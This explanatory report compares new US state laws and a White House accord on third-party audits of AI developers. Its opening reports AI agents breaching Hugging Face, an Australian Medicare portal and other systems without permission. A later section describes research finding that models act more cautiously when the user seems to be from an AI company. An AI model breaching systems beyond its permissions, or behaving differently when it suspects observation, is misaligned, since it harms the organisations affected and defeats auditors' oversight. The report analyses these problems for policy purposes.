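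Incidents involving AI agents increased the demand for auditors during 2026. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Another breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn about it until September, Information Age reported in November. Anthropic reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed an incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to a commentary by MLex (2026), policymakers increasingly don't want developers to grade themselves if their own agents can surprise them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited "recent incidents" when he signed two laws on auditors on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI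 auditors* (2026).

The incidents probably sped up these laws more than they caused them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that state legislators were already working on audits before the attack on Hugging Face. (The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills.)

### Illinois and the developer's own safety rules

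The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require third-party audits of frontier developers. The act requires audits of any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that had revenue, with its affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous year. Few companies are likely to meet both conditions.

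Each of these companies must publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks and covers ten topics, including how the company sets risk thresholds, secures its models and uses outside experts. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon such as a bioweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

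As DLA Piper (2026) explains, the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's section on frameworks, which includes following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

The result of an audit therefore depends largely on what the company promises. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons, but skips one test. Another promises only to consider outside tests, and decides not to run any. An auditor could report a deviation only at the first company, although it tests far more. The frameworks will at least be public, so outsiders can see which company promised less.

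The company must give the auditor all the materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. To protect secrets, it can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety from the copy, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general also gets the redacted copy, and the law creates no clear right to see the full report.

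A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the law. Illinois can't use it to stop a company from releasing a model after a bad audit, whereas California's Department of Motor Vehicles could bar Waymo's cars from freeways.

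Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. To qualify, an incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The incidents that made audits popular might not meet this definition, and the breach of the Medicare portal probably would not have.

### California's rules for auditors

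California's two new laws regulate auditors but do not require any company to hire one. The first, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to report its audit findings.

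An earlier, more ambitious version of the law would have had a commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for companies that wanted to do substantially better, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

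The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Auditors must describe their procedures and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of those procedures. They must also give the company a report, which it doesn't have to publish, covering the results, recommended fixes and anything they could not assess.

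People can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem. The law sets no penalty for a company whose audit goes badly, so any penalty would have to come from whichever state law the company had broken.

A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition is broader than Illinois's in that it covers any AI system, including a hospital's or a bank's. But the auditor's task is to assess controls. If a state law required a bank to have a person review every loan that its software refuses, an auditor could confirm that the bank has trained reviewers and keeps records without finding out how many wrongful refusals the reviewers missed.

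SB 813 could do more to support testing of AI systems where they are used. When the agency decides whether to recognise an independent verification organisation (IVO), it must consider whether the organisation can assess the risks of a system or model "in operation". Such an IVO could, for example, test a hospital's finished system on the hospital's own cases, but the hospital would have to choose to pay for the test.

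### Virginia's study and the White House Accord

Virginia's HB 797 directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition. The state has not yet created any duties for companies or auditors, but legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the document, which describes four layers of oversight:

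1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

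Like the auditor in Illinois, the external auditor has to assess the company's internal controls. But none of the four layers requires anyone to publish a finding, and the agreement creates no new legal duty. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

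The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for settling what they should check.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 | White House Accord |
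|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Nobody, under these laws | Nobody | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Checked against | The law's section on frameworks, including the company's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Not yet decided | The company's own controls, with minimum standards to come |
| Who audits | A competent firm with no financial ties to the company | A registered auditor | Possibly a licensed auditor | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, not defined |
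| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No general right, but auditors must disclose gaps | Not yet decided | Not specified |
| Published | A summary and a redacted report | Information about auditors, not their findings | Nothing | No duty to publish |
| After a failure | Fines | Auditors can lose their registration | Nothing | The board committee should ensure repairs |

### What a hospital or bank would still not know

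Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe and a bank buys an assistant that discusses investments with customers. Both run on a model whose developer has passed its Illinois audit. The hospital's managers can read that the developer tests its models for biological weapons risks and protects them from theft, but they don't know how often the scribe leaves an allergy out of a note, or whether busy doctors notice the omission. The bank doesn't know whether its assistant recommends risky funds to pensioners or reveals one customer's balance to another.

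The Illinois law comes closest to addressing deployment contexts by requiring every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model. The report lists the model's intended uses, its languages and any general restrictions on its use. A hospital could learn from it, before signing a contract, that the developer doesn't intend the model for medical notes. But the law doesn't require the developer to test the intended uses. The law also uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to others, and it doesn't cover what a hospital does with the model afterwards.

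This division of work is partly sensible, because a hospital can't find out for itself whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, and a developer can't inspect thousands of hospitals. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if major risks fall outside an audit's scope, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. A bank's purchasing department, for example, could easily write "independently audited" next to an assistant's name and skip its own test.

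### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

An auditor's independence depends heavily on who can give it work and take it away. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. California lets IVOs accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but those fees can't depend on the findings either. Registered auditors in California also can't examine systems or controls they designed.

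These rules don't address the auditor's interest in being hired again. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the work for five more years. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client at once from 10% to 50%, it reduces the auditor's expected fees by about $4 million. This pressure remains even if each year's fee is fixed, as Illinois law requires, because the developer can still choose a friendlier auditor the following year.

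Auditors may also hope for jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred them from joining such a company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bans individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. A longer ban might have discouraged good people from becoming auditors, since AI developers are the main employers of people with the necessary skills. The final law does keep a rule that former employees can't audit work they were responsible for at a company until 12 months after they leave.

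The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and collect fees from AI companies that opt in. The clearinghouse, rather than the company, would choose the auditor for each audit.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company choice, as in Illinois and the Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
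| Registration, as in California | The company, from a public list | The company | The company, or the state by removing the auditor from the list |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Participating companies, through pooled fees | Presumably the clearinghouse |

The best evidence for this kind of arrangement comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and her colleagues published an experiment in 2013 with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed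 to the improvement. An AI auditor's conclusions would also be harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

The opt-in fees are a weakness of the proposal. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and one that dislikes its auditor could threaten to leave and stop paying. The clearinghouse would then face some of the pressure that individual auditors face now. The federation also wants direct government oversight of auditing firms, but it warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, so Congress would have to protect the clearinghouse from politicians as well as from companies.

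Pooled fees could also suit small deployers, although the federation's proposal is mainly about model developers. If 200 shops each paid $500 a year, the $100,000 would cover roughly 7 to 13 tests at the prices estimated earlier for Singapore's pilot. A clearinghouse could choose which shops to test at random, so each shop would have some reason to check its own chatbot in case it was picked.

### What auditors can see

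Independent auditors still need enough access to find problems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the company's own risk staff and the right to publish what they find. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* includes a response from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He argued that auditors mainly need to talk to employees, because giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Illinois's law guarantees auditors access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews.

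But auditors who work alongside employees may befriend them. Chiodo worries about auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could reduce this risk by rotating the auditors, although each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works. Chiodo and Edwards also distrust Amodei's plan to let Anthropic redact sensitive information. Amodei says the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

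A model's behaviour can also mislead an auditor. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. To address this, Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when nothing suggests a test, much as OpenAI does when it replays real conversations. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

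Auditors' access varies so much that two reports called "audits" can deserve very different amounts of trust. In a January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Miles Brundage and his colleagues propose four assurance levels to make the difference clear. These range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous verification of the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

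Illinois doesn't specify which level an audit must reach. A yearly audit based on reading documents at the company's premises would be near the bottom. The levels measure how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions, whatever those conclusions are about, so the hospital would learn nothing about its scribe from even a top-level audit of a developer's defences against weapons misuse.

### Objections and replies

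MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions and requirements in the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers, apart from Illinois's audits. The states therefore disagree less than one would expect from companies' complaints that every state is writing its own rules, or from Levi and colleagues' description of an "emerging patchwork". OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict and includes independent audits. The Accord would probably not qualify, since it is a voluntary promise and its four layers don't include reporting incidents to the government. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a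 discussion draft from June, has a part on independent verification, but Congress has not passed it.

A more serious objection is that there is no agreed way to do these audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and difficult to predict how people will use a system in different deployment contexts. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for similar reasons and warned that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, told the same hearing that businesses depend on audited accounts.

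The comparison with accounting is only partly convincing, because accountants have had decades to agree on what a correct account looks like. California's timetable is a better answer to the Chamber, because the agency must identify standards for IVOs a year before the registry opens. Auditors must also follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised requires less new science than measuring how dangerous its model is. Waiting for mature methods also has a drawback, since auditors learn partly by doing audits.

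There may not be enough auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs somebody to match every role in the development team, and developers can pay such people very well. Illinois's law covers so few companies that a small number of audit firms could probably do the work. A similar rule for deployers would be much harder to staff, because thousands of hospitals, banks and employers would each need an auditor who understands both AI and their business. Singapore's accredited testers are one possible model, though Singapore is also starting with a small group.

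Finally, audits can protect companies better than they protect the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do this, or could miss the harms that affect people most. It argues that third-party assessment needs eight conditions to be effective, and cites New York City's narrow law on hiring tools as a rule that did little to change employers' behaviour. Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This compromise is reasonable because a careful company should get some credit. But if the bank's auditor had checked only staff training and record-keeping, a jury might still give the audit too much weight when deciding whether the bank's advice was careless.

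Some of the people calling for better audits also sell them. Desai runs Schellman, which audits companies for AIUC-1. She points out that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. She is right about the gap, and her article discloses that Schellman provides such services. But her remedies include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would favour established firms like hers over newer competitors. California's AB 1405 has a similar effect. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules automatically satisfy its standards for independence and reports. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them, while the Government Operations Agency can investigate other auditors.
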